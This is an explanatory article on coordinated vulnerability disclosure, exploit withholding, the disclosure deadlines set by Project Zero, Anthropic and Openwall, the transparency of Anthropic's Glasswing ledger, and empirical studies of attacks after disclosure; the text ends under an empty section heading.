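# Withholding exploit code when disclosing software vulnerabilities, and what it implies for partial AI answers

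## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the steps between them

Anyone who finds a security flaw in software has to decide how much to tell others. A common choice is to announce the flaw and what it puts at risk, but withhold the code that shows how to attack it, for a few weeks or for good. Users then know they need to update, while attackers, at least in theory, still have to work out the attack themselves. Researchers and software companies have argued about this practice since the 1990s, and governments now recommend a version of it.

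### The basic terms

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as any condition or behavior that lets someone violate a system's security policy, whether or not that policy is written down. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to produce some effect, which can be as harmless as showing that the vulnerability is real.

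Imagine a free photo viewer that runs on a few million computers. Every image file begins with a short header, which includes the length of the picture's caption. The viewer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the caption, then copies in as many characters as the header specifies. Its programmers forgot to check that the caption fits. No camera writes captions that are too long, so nobody notices the mistake for years. But a person who builds an image file by hand can make the caption spill into memory that the program uses for other things. This will probably crash the program. With enough skill, the same person may be able to control what spills where, and so take over the program on the computer of anyone who opens the picture.

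MITRE's *CWSS v0.8*, a scheme for scoring software weaknesses, uses this kind of mistake to distinguish a weakness from a vulnerability. The missing check creates a vulnerability only if an outsider can influence the input and the input can end up in a space too small for it. A viewer that opened only its own built-in icons would have a bug but no vulnerability.

A proof of concept (PoC) is code published to show that a flaw is real. For the photo viewer, it might be a picture that crashes the program or one that takes it over. People use the same term for both, which causes some confusion. A patch is the vendor's fix, which here might be one added line that rejects captions that do not fit. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances, the individual installed copies. The patch repairs the product on the day it comes out, but each copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it.

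A CVE ID is the public serial number of a vulnerability. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, or one of the bodies it has authorized assigns the number, so that everyone can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. Exploitation in the wild means real attacks on systems whose owners did not agree to them. A flaw that attackers use before its public disclosure is a zero-day, and a flaw that they use afterwards is an n-day. (CERT/CC avoids the word "zero-day" because it is so hard to define.)

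### Grades of information

Suppose a researcher finds the missing check. The researcher and the vendor can disclose nothing, a finished attack, or any of several levels of detail in between.

| What the public has | What a defender gains | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word that the viewer has a flaw | A reason to avoid the program, and nothing to install | Search the whole program for the flaw, then write the attack |
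| An advisory with the flaw's type and severity | A basis for deciding how urgent it is; perhaps a workaround, such as blocking one image format | Search a much smaller part of the program |
| The patch | The repair itself | Compare the old and new versions, find the change and work out how to reach it |
| A root-cause explanation | Means to judge the patch, look for the same mistake elsewhere and write detection rules | Build a file that triggers the flaw |
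| A PoC that only causes a crash | A test of whether a given computer is vulnerable and whether the patch works | Turn the crash into control of the program |
| A working exploit | Proof of the full impact, and a realistic test of other defenses | Adapt it to real targets and deliver it |
| A packaged attack tool | Convenience for professional testers | Pick a target and run it |

In practice, these steps are not always separate. Vendors often publish the advisory and the patch together. For open-source software, the patch comes close to explaining the root cause, because anyone can see which lines changed. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, an early attempt to write down rules for disclosure, noted that some flaws cannot be described in detail without enabling an attack. One example would be a secret password built into every router of a given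 model, since describing the flaw in detail would reveal the password.

The first edition of the CERT guide, from the Software Engineering Institute (2017), advises people who know of an unpublished flaw, "Don't tease." The guide reports from experience that a skillful person who knows only that some feature of a product has a vulnerability can find it, though it gives no count of cases. Still, hinting at a flaw probably does users more harm than good while they have no fix to install.

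A patch reveals even more. Christey and Wysopal told vendors and customers not to assume that missing details will prevent an exploit. If the source code is public, anyone with a copy can locate the flaw. If it isn't, an attacker can reverse-engineer the patch to see how the program changed and infer what was wrong. So once a patch is out, withholding the explanation slows attackers but doesn't make their work impossible.

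The work needed to turn a crash into a working exploit varies a great deal. CVSS, the standard system for scoring severity, rates the state of exploit code separately. Since version 4.0, released in 2023, the grades have been "unreported", "proof of concept" and "attacked". CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* also lists an older set that gives a better indication of the work left to an attacker. From lowest to highest, its grades were "unproven", "proof of concept", "functional" and "high". Proof-of-concept code did not work in all situations and might need a lot of hand tuning by a skilled attacker, while functional code worked in most situations where the flaw was exploitable. A flaw would generally count as unproven if nobody had published code or a demonstration, so the older scheme made little distinction between a rumor and a full root-cause explanation. Christey and Wysopal warned that a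 crash from an overlong input is a sign that a carefully crafted program could run an attacker's own instructions. The finder and the vendor may lack the skill to write that program, but somebody else may have it later.

Once one person has written a packaged tool, anyone can copy it for free and run it without skill or understanding. Schneier (2001), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, argued that software can "separate skill from ability" in a way that has no real counterpart elsewhere. He judged, without measuring it, that this increases the danger by "orders of magnitude". A comment reproduced in the blog post *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* (2010) gives the typical sequence: details of a proof of concept or a targeted attack appear, an exploit becomes public, criminals' ready-made kits include it, and then several families of malware use it.

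### From secrecy to coordination

In Schneier's account, people who found flaws in the early years of computer networks told the vendor quietly. After 1988 they could tell CERT, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published only when a fix existed. Vendors therefore had little reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many flaws went unfixed for years. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members published vulnerabilities regardless of what the vendor did. This became the full disclosure movement.

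The main argument for full disclosure is that public knowledge of a flaw pressures vendors to fix it. Schneier added that the researcher who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it, since attackers have sometimes known for months or years. He also argued that partial disclosure fails. If a researcher publishes only a vague statement, the vendor can deny the flaw, and if the researcher publishes the science without code, the vendor can call it theoretical. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system HDCP and withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical, and customers could not judge who was right. On this view, outsiders also need demonstration code to verify that a patch works.

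*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), written by the manager of Microsoft's security response center, argues against publishing exploit code. Five worms (programs that spread by themselves) had done billions of dollars of damage within a year. Each used a vulnerability for which step-by-step exploit instructions had been published, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators need the fix but not the exploit instructions, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin.

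The copying is good evidence that published exploits save worm authors work. It does not show that the worms would never have appeared otherwise. Culp conceded that some worm authors are quite smart, and claimed only that restraint would "raise the bar". He also noted that patches for these flaws had been available for as much as a year, but few users had installed them. Publishing the exploits had not frightened most users into patching, and a delay of a few weeks would probably not have protected them either.

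Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their tone suggests. Schneier thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice. Culp had no objection to publishing which products a flaw affects, what damage it allows and how to prevent it. They disagreed about whether to publish detailed explanations and demonstration code, which fall between those basic facts and easy-to-use exploits.

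Christey, of MITRE, and Wysopal, of the security firm @stake, tried to turn this middle ground into a procedure in February 2002. Under their proposal, the vendor should try to fix the flaw within 30 days. It could then ask for a "grace period" of up to 30 days, in which customers repair their systems while the finder withholds details that would help someone write an exploit. They acknowledged that some customers want those details to judge whether the fix suits their systems, and that the makers of vulnerability scanners and intrusion detectors use them to recognize the flaw or the attack. They had proposed the text to the Internet Engineering Task Force but later withdrew it because that body deals with technical protocols, not human conduct.

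Their word "responsible" was itself disputed. Vendors called it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, finders called it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched, and CERT/CC came to prefer "coordinated". Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) presented that term as a way past the dispute, in which each side believes its own method keeps users safest. In a press release, Microsoft (2010) called the policy "a reframing of responsible disclosure", which suggests that the wording changed more than the practice.

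The main argument for coordination is that publicity helps users only if they can act on it. Thomlinson (2010) wrote for Microsoft, in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the risk to customers is "greatly amplified" without coordination to supply an update or a tested workaround. Coordination is now official advice in several countries. In July 2026, the US signals intelligence agency NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Japanese and Dutch bodies published guidance for suppliers on setting up a coordinated disclosure program (NSA, 2026).

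### How much, to whom and when

People coordinating a disclosure must still decide what to publish. In *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, CERT/CC frames this as a question of how much information to release, to whom and when. It places every disclosure between two extremes, telling everyone everything at once and telling no one anything ever, and holds that neither is best for society. In an older version of the page, CERT/CC based that claim on a 2006 study of attack frequency by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang.

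The Software Engineering Institute lists four policies for how much to disclose about a flaw. The people who know of it can disclose nothing, tell only the vendor's customers, publish part of what they know, or publish all of it, typically with exploit code. Withholding the exploit falls under the third policy, called limited or partial disclosure. Its purpose is to slow reverse engineering and exploit development long enough for the vendor to produce a fix and for users to install it, while telling users enough to protect themselves in the meantime. In coordinated disclosure, as *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes it, the finder publishes full details once a patch is available, sometimes after a further wait for people to install it.

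The withholding is also selective. Christey and Wysopal wanted the vendor to get everything, including any program or script that would help reproduce the flaw. Companies that build the same component into their own products may also need early notice, and operators of important infrastructure sometimes do too. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the Software Engineering Institute says that once enough people have been told, one might as well go public.

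The Software Engineering Institute treats an announced disclosure deadline (45 to 90 days was normal in 2017) as the start of a negotiation. Attacks already under way, or a vendor who denies the problem, are reasons to publish early, while honest progress on a fix or a flaw in a safety-critical system is a reason to wait.

Waiting too long is risky because other people may find the same flaw. Estimates of how often this happens vary nearly tenfold. Finifter and colleagues found that more than one party had independently discovered 15 of 668 Chrome vulnerabilities, about 2 percent. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. Herr and Schneier estimated that someone else finds 11 to 20 percent of browser flaws and 22 percent of Android flaws within a year. These studies measure different things, and all predate AI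 systems that can search code for flaws.

Developers of AI models now make a similar choice about questions on dangerous subjects. A model can explain what a hazard is, why it arises and how to guard against it, but leave out the steps that would cause it. OpenAI trains its models toward a version of this, which it calls safe completion. On the scale above, such a partial answer falls somewhere near the advisory or the root-cause explanation. The reasoning behind limited disclosure applies only if working out the missing part takes an attacker significant time and defenders can use that time, for example to install a patch. A partial AI answer may meet neither condition, because there may be no patch to wait for and the person asking may be able to get the rest from another source or by asking another question.

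## How disclosure rules release information in stages

In a disclosure rule, someone who finds flaws commits in advance to what they will publish and when. The rule can set a deadline for the vendor, a delay between the patch and the technical details, and a list of people who are told early. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic rewrote their rules within three days of each other. Both shortened the deadline because AI models have made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. They reached opposite conclusions about the delay between the patch and the technical details.

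In the example of the photo viewer with the unchecked caption, the finder publishes at the deadline even if the viewer's programmers haven't answered the report. The delay, called soak time, gives users a few weeks to install the patch. Early notice lets companies that bundle the viewer with their own products have their updates ready the day the patch is released.

### Why finders set deadlines

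Under the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor decided when a flaw became public. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, had worked this way for more than a decade before the team formed. Project Zero (2019) reports that vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others.

Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds vendors up. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how disclosure affects the time vendors take to patch. At any given moment, disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch. In a hypothetical case where a vendor has a 1 percent chance of finishing a patch on any given day, half of such patches would be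 out after about ten weeks. Raising the chance to 2.5 percent would cut that to about four weeks. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and vendors responded more quickly to severe flaws. They responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, so who publishes a flaw seems to matter.

This supports deadlines only indirectly. The study measured the effect of disclosure itself, but a deadline works mostly through the threat of disclosure. A vendor that rushes out a patch on day 80 to avoid publication on day 90 has responded to the deadline without any disclosure. The result is also only about patches, so it doesn't show whether attackers did more damage in the meantime.

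Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and in February 2015 it began to allow 14 more if a fix was nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws it handled between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra two weeks. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There is no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying work on other people's reports.

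Project Zero argued that publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers little help, and so adds little danger for the people who use the software. A typical report covers one of several flaws that a complete attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found a flaw of their own. A patch also tended to follow soon after a missed deadline. I think this argument was reasonable while skilled labor was scarce, but it is weaker now that models can do much of that labor.

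### Project Zero drops soak time

In 2020, Project Zero tried a simple rule called "Full 90". It published everything 90 days after the report, whether the patch had come out on day 5 or day 89. The team hoped that vendors who wanted more time for users to update would patch earlier. Willis (2021) reported for the team that patches didn't come noticeably sooner, and that vendors still worried about details appearing before most users had updated.

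The team therefore switched to "90+30". If the vendor patched within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published them immediately. A vendor that expected to finish by day 104 could ask for the two-week extension, but Project Zero deducted those days from the 30-day wait and published the details by day 120 at the latest.

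Willis acknowledged that defenders would also lack the details for those 30 days, which makes it harder, for example, to decide which patches to install first. He expected to shorten both periods gradually, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but 90+30 stayed in force for more than five years.

Project Zero returned to Full 90 on 13 November 2026. This time the 90-day period will shorten, to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to large language models, which help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw. A flaw reported today is therefore a more urgent danger than one reported a year ago.

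Models also make it much quicker to work out a flaw from its patch. Silvanovich calls zero time between patch and exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that assumption, soak time withholds the details almost exclusively from defenders, and it can give users a false sense of secrecy.

The third reason is administrative. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. A fixed date makes that agreement unnecessary and lets both sides automate the process.

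Vendors objected to applying a 30-day deadline immediately, despite the argument that secrecy is worth little. They said a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still speeding up their work. They also warned that they might end up fixing Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delaying disclosure still has some short-term benefit, though a declining one.

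A flaw's severity does not change the disclosure date. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero reports only flaws with a substantial impact, so the rule never applies to trivial ones.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* makes a few exceptions. It sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. The team publishes at once if someone else has made the details public, and earlier than planned if the vendor asks. It may also wait longer if publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale and a delay could help prevent it. It has done so five times in 12 years, including a 216-day wait for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws.

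Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Its *Reporting Transparency* list shows, for example, that Apple received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. This is the least detailed level of disclosure, and the Software Engineering Institute advised against even that. Project Zero argues that all complex software has flaws, so naming a large product gives an attacker no useful information. That argument is more convincing for an operating system than for a small program, which an AI model could search in full.

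### Anthropic keeps it

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, and reports what it finds to vendors and to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The new terms apply to reports from 1 January 2027.

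The main reason is rediscovery. A 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw would probably stay private for months, but Anthropic no longer believes it will. It says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no rate. Anthropic also argues that models can help write fixes, so maintainers should need less time.

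Outside evidence of rediscovery is thin. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Anthropic's findings since April 2026. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, when Anthropic's public record listed 202 fixed flaws. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, describes an OpenSSL flaw for which the security company AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. These cases show that other people find the same flaws, but not how often attackers do, because attackers don't report what they find.

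Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before it publishes full technical details, so that users can install the fix first. Anthropic may shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress, and may lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

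The policy leaves more to judgment than Project Zero's does. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. For a flaw under attack, the deadline is seven days, with seven more on request. Anthropic will agree to a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic hasn't said which deadline those follow, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

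Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic ties the deadline to severity, and it generally defers to the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, which is often. According to Garrity, of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gets 15 more days to fix it.

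### One flaw under three rules

Suppose the finder reports the photo viewer's flaw on 1 March 2027, and everyone agrees it is critical. The table shows when full technical details would appear, depending on when the vendor releases a patch.

| Rule | Patched on 21 March | Patched on 25 April | Never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's old 90+30 | 20 April | 25 May | 30 May |
| Project Zero's Full 60 | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
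| Anthropic's rule for 2027 | 20 April | 31 March | 31 March |

When a vendor patches quickly, Full 60 keeps the details private for longer than the old rule did, even though it abolishes soak time. The old rule released the details 30 days after the patch. Full 60 releases them 60 days after the report, which is earlier only if the vendor takes more than 30 days to patch. The vendor that patches on 21 March gets 40 days of secrecy that Project Zero itself considers nearly worthless, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Once the limit is 30 days, the same vendor would get ten days of secrecy.

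Anthropic's rule is much harder on slow vendors. If the vendor needs until 25 April to release its patch, the flaw would be published more than three weeks earlier, or 11 days earlier if the vendor had obtained the 14-day extension. A short delay near the deadline also matters a lot under this rule. A patch on 30 March keeps the full details private until 29 April, but a patch two days later comes after they have been published. This gives vendors a strong reason to hurry, and perhaps to release a patch they haven't tested properly. Under Full 60, a two-day delay in the patch doesn't change the publication date.

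Anthropic's policy is unclear about when it will release details of a patched flaw. In one sentence, Anthropic promises to share details with defenders after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but in another it promises to wait 30 days after a patch before giving full details. Garrity called an earlier version contradictory in June, and the new version keeps both sentences with shorter time limits. The policy probably means that Anthropic may publish some information with the patch on 21 March and the rest on 20 April.

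Other finders draw a different conclusion from the fact that patches reveal flaws. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any published patch as public disclosure, so its advisory on the photo viewer would appear on 21 March, sooner than under the other three rules. If no patch came, VulnCheck would wait longer than the other three, publishing after 120 days, on 29 June, with no extensions.

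### Telling some people first

Many organizations package the same open-source programs into their own versions of Linux, called distributions, and each has to release its own update. If a flaw first becomes public through one distribution's patch, users of all the others are exposed until their own distributions release one.

Openwall, an open-source security project, runs two private mailing lists where someone who finds a flaw can report it under embargo. One, linux-distros, is only for Linux distributions, and the other includes other Unix-like systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits the embargo to 14 days, though Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may use the information only to prepare fixes for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They may share it only with colleagues who need it for that work,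 and they may not even hint at it elsewhere.

To join the list, a distribution also needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of disclosure, since early notice is wasted on one that takes months. Someone already active in the community must vouch for the applicant. Anyone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, must first report it to the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix before telling the list.

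When the embargo ends, the finder must publish enough for outsiders to fix the flaw too. The finder may delay or withhold exploit code, though Openwall encourages publishing it between one and 30 days after the announcement. Openwall suggests matching the delay to the time others would need to develop the exploit independently, so the suggested delay would be an afternoon if a model could write the exploit in that time. This is probably the clearest explanation of soak time in any of these rules, because it bases the delay on how long the secret will last.

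The rule used to require a finder who gave the list an exploit to publish it within seven days of the announcement. As a side effect, finders who didn't want an exploit to become public had a reason to keep it from the distributions as well. The requirement became a point of contention with the kernel's security team during the handling of StackRot, a kernel flaw disclosed in July 2023 (Openwall, 2023). Solar Designer (2023) announced the relaxed version that September in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*.

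Microsoft makes a similar choice with security companies. Members of its Active Protections Program receive information about flaws shortly before the monthly patches, so their products can recognize attacks from the first day. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time of the patches, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the information. The next month, it told Bloomberg that it had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch.

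By default, Project Zero refuses to share vulnerability details with third parties before public disclosure. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. VulnCheck, by contrast, may give its paying customers details while the vendor is still working on a patch.

AI has also strained embargoes in another way. Stanley (2026) coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, which already limit embargoes to 90 days. In April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he described processes "bursting at the seams". Handling so many reports in private had led to accidents that broke embargoes early, and developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with the fixes. Making reports public on arrival would let many more people help.

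His colleagues countered that some AI providers promise in their contracts not to learn from customers' prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than any of the embargoes. They also argued that searching with these models is slow and expensive, so others might not find the same flaw even though they could. Stanley settled on telling colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

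### Proof without details

A finder who keeps the details of a flaw private has trouble proving that the flaw exists. Ferguson had this problem with his undisclosed break of HDCP in 2001, and Anthropic had it in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. The project gives companies and open-source groups access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious flaws but could show very few of them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it.

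Cryptographic hashes solve part of this problem. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to construct a second document with the same string. A finder can therefore publish the hash of a report today and the report itself months later. Anyone can then hash the report and check that it hasn't changed.

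Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company discloses each vulnerability in stages. Anthropic first writes a file in a fixed format with the project's name, the flaw's location, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the proof of concept. It then publishes the file's SHA-3-512 hash in a public ledger. The ledger shows only this hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the project's name, the type of flaw and a link to a page about the finding.

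A matching hash proves that the file existed, unaltered, when the hash became public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, because a mistaken report can be hashed too. The date is also weak evidence, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in the ledger. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so outsiders could confirm most dates only to within months.

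Anthropic publishes totals alongside the hashes. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws, most without outside review, to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of these, about 12 percent. In May the share was 6 percent, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures quoted in a message archived by Openwall (2026). "Disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, though it is easy to mistake for published, according to the same message.

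VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher account. It counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September, although the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), written for a German trade site, compares the two sets of figures. The 217 are entries the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of patching, though it is still small. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as public, but the public can see little more than a hash for most of them.

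Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of its own, so the increase shows that it had been counting some flaws twice. VulnCheck's argument is weaker here, because it takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them, and the increase is not evidence of that.

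The criticism of the 94.2 percent figure is stronger. The figure covers about a sixth of the candidates, and it includes real flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. VulnCheck contrasts it with the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Those reports came from Anthropic's scanning service, which sends findings without human review to maintainers who have agreed to this. They are a poor test of the reviewed findings, but they show how much checking the service leaves to maintainers.

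The backlog matters more for disclosure than the dispute over totals. A deadline starts when the finder reports a flaw, so it doesn't limit how long a flaw can go unreported. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. In June, Garrity estimated that clearing the candidates at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, the unreported flaws are at risk too, and their maintainers don't know about them.

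Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. In June, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, by Garrity's count. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of critical and high-severity flaws, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. There may be good reasons to give overworked volunteers more time, but a deadline speeds up patching only if vendors expect the finder to keep to it. Project Zero spent years publishing unpatched flaws on schedule to establish that expectation.

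## What happens to attacks after a vulnerability is disclosed

Delaying the technical details of a flaw protects users only if publishing them would lead attackers to act sooner or more often. Across several studies, attacks tend to start sooner when a flaw becomes public, but the evidence that disclosure increases their total number is weak. Most of these studies treat disclosure as one event, which can include a description, a patch and sometimes exploit code, so they can't separate the effect of the exploit code from the rest.

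### Why attacks could rise or fall

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) began with a simple model of an attacker's profit in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* An exploit has a fixed cost C, and each attack costs a further c. If a fraction n of computers have the flaw, and a fraction θ of those are patched, an attack on a random computer succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). If each success is worth ρ, an attacker who launches k attacks earns a profit of ρkn(1 − θ) − ck − C.

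Suppose an attacker can email 100,000 malicious pictures at a cent each. One recipient in ten uses the photo viewer, control of a computer is worth $1, and the exploit costs $5,000 to develop. If nobody has patched, the attacker spends $6,000 and earns $10,000. If half of the users have patched, the attacker earns only $5,000 and loses money. But the patch may also show attackers where the flaw is. If that cuts the cost of the exploit to $2,000, the attacker spends $3,000 in total, and the attack is profitable until 70 percent of users have patched.

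More attackers also learn about a flaw once it is published. Whether attacks rise or fall therefore depends on how much attackers learn and how quickly users protect themselves. Arora and colleagues concluded that theory couldn't determine which would happen, so they examined data.

### Attacks on newly public flaws

Arora and colleagues took their data from 14 honeypots, computers connected to the internet with no legitimate users, so almost anything sent to them is suspicious. The honeypots stored all their traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Arora and colleagues picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for attempts to exploit them. Because the traffic was stored, they could also find attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

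Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked. Secret flaws averaged 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws without a patch 0.45, and patched flaws 0.07. The three groups contain different flaws, so these averages don't show how publication affects attacks on any one flaw. Two ways of adjusting for this gave conflicting estimates, which the table shows as changes in attacks per computer per day.

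| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a public flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in group averages from one period to the next | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

The methods disagree about whether patching a public flaw reduces attacks. A further model, which accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, again found that it does. The study's main result, also from this model, is that attacks spike and then gradually decline when a vendor patches a previously unpublished flaw. This makes sense because such a patch reveals the flaw at the same time as it offers a fix.

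The size of these effects is very uncertain. The 0.74 in the table is the average of eight comparisons between periods. Three of them, all for January 2003, account for the whole increase, and each has a standard error of about 2. The other five average roughly zero. A burst of attacks on one or two flaws could have produced this pattern.

The delays before the first attack are easier to interpret. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days after when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues inferred that attackers were using patches to develop exploits faster. In 2003 they would have had to do this by hand. The vendors that had patches ready may also have been more attractive targets, so the patch may not explain the whole difference.

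Arora and colleagues counted attempted attacks on decoys but didn't measure damage, so their data can't justify rejecting both extremes of disclosure, though CERT/CC once relied on this study to do so.

Antivirus records show a much larger jump. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks in data from the security company Symantec. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws in Windows software, then checked whether anyone had downloaded those files before the flaws became public. The download records came from 11 million computers and went back to February 2008.

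"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

That range partly reflects how few attacks there were at the start. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and several had reached only one. The counting method also changed on the disclosure date. Until then, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of files they later identified as malicious. After that, they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus software, which had new signatures for the attacks. The detection records start only in December 2009, after half of the flaws had become public. The change in counting could explain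 a doubling, but probably not a 100,000-fold increase.

The data also lack a comparison group to show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret. A rise in attacks may lead to disclosure, since a growing attack is easier to notice. Attackers may also hurry to use an exploit before it loses its value. In 2011, whoever attacked the security company RSA sent the same exploit file to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw became public.

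All 18 flaws already had working exploits in circulation, and Bilge and Dumitras thought that other criminals had reused them. If so, withholding a proof of concept would have done little to prevent the increase in attacks. The result is better evidence about what happens once a secret attack becomes known than about how much a researcher should publish. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), the same researchers noted that both sides of the full disclosure debate expect attacks to increase after disclosure. The two sides disagree about whether faster patching is worth the additional attacks.

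### Earlier attacks, but about the same total

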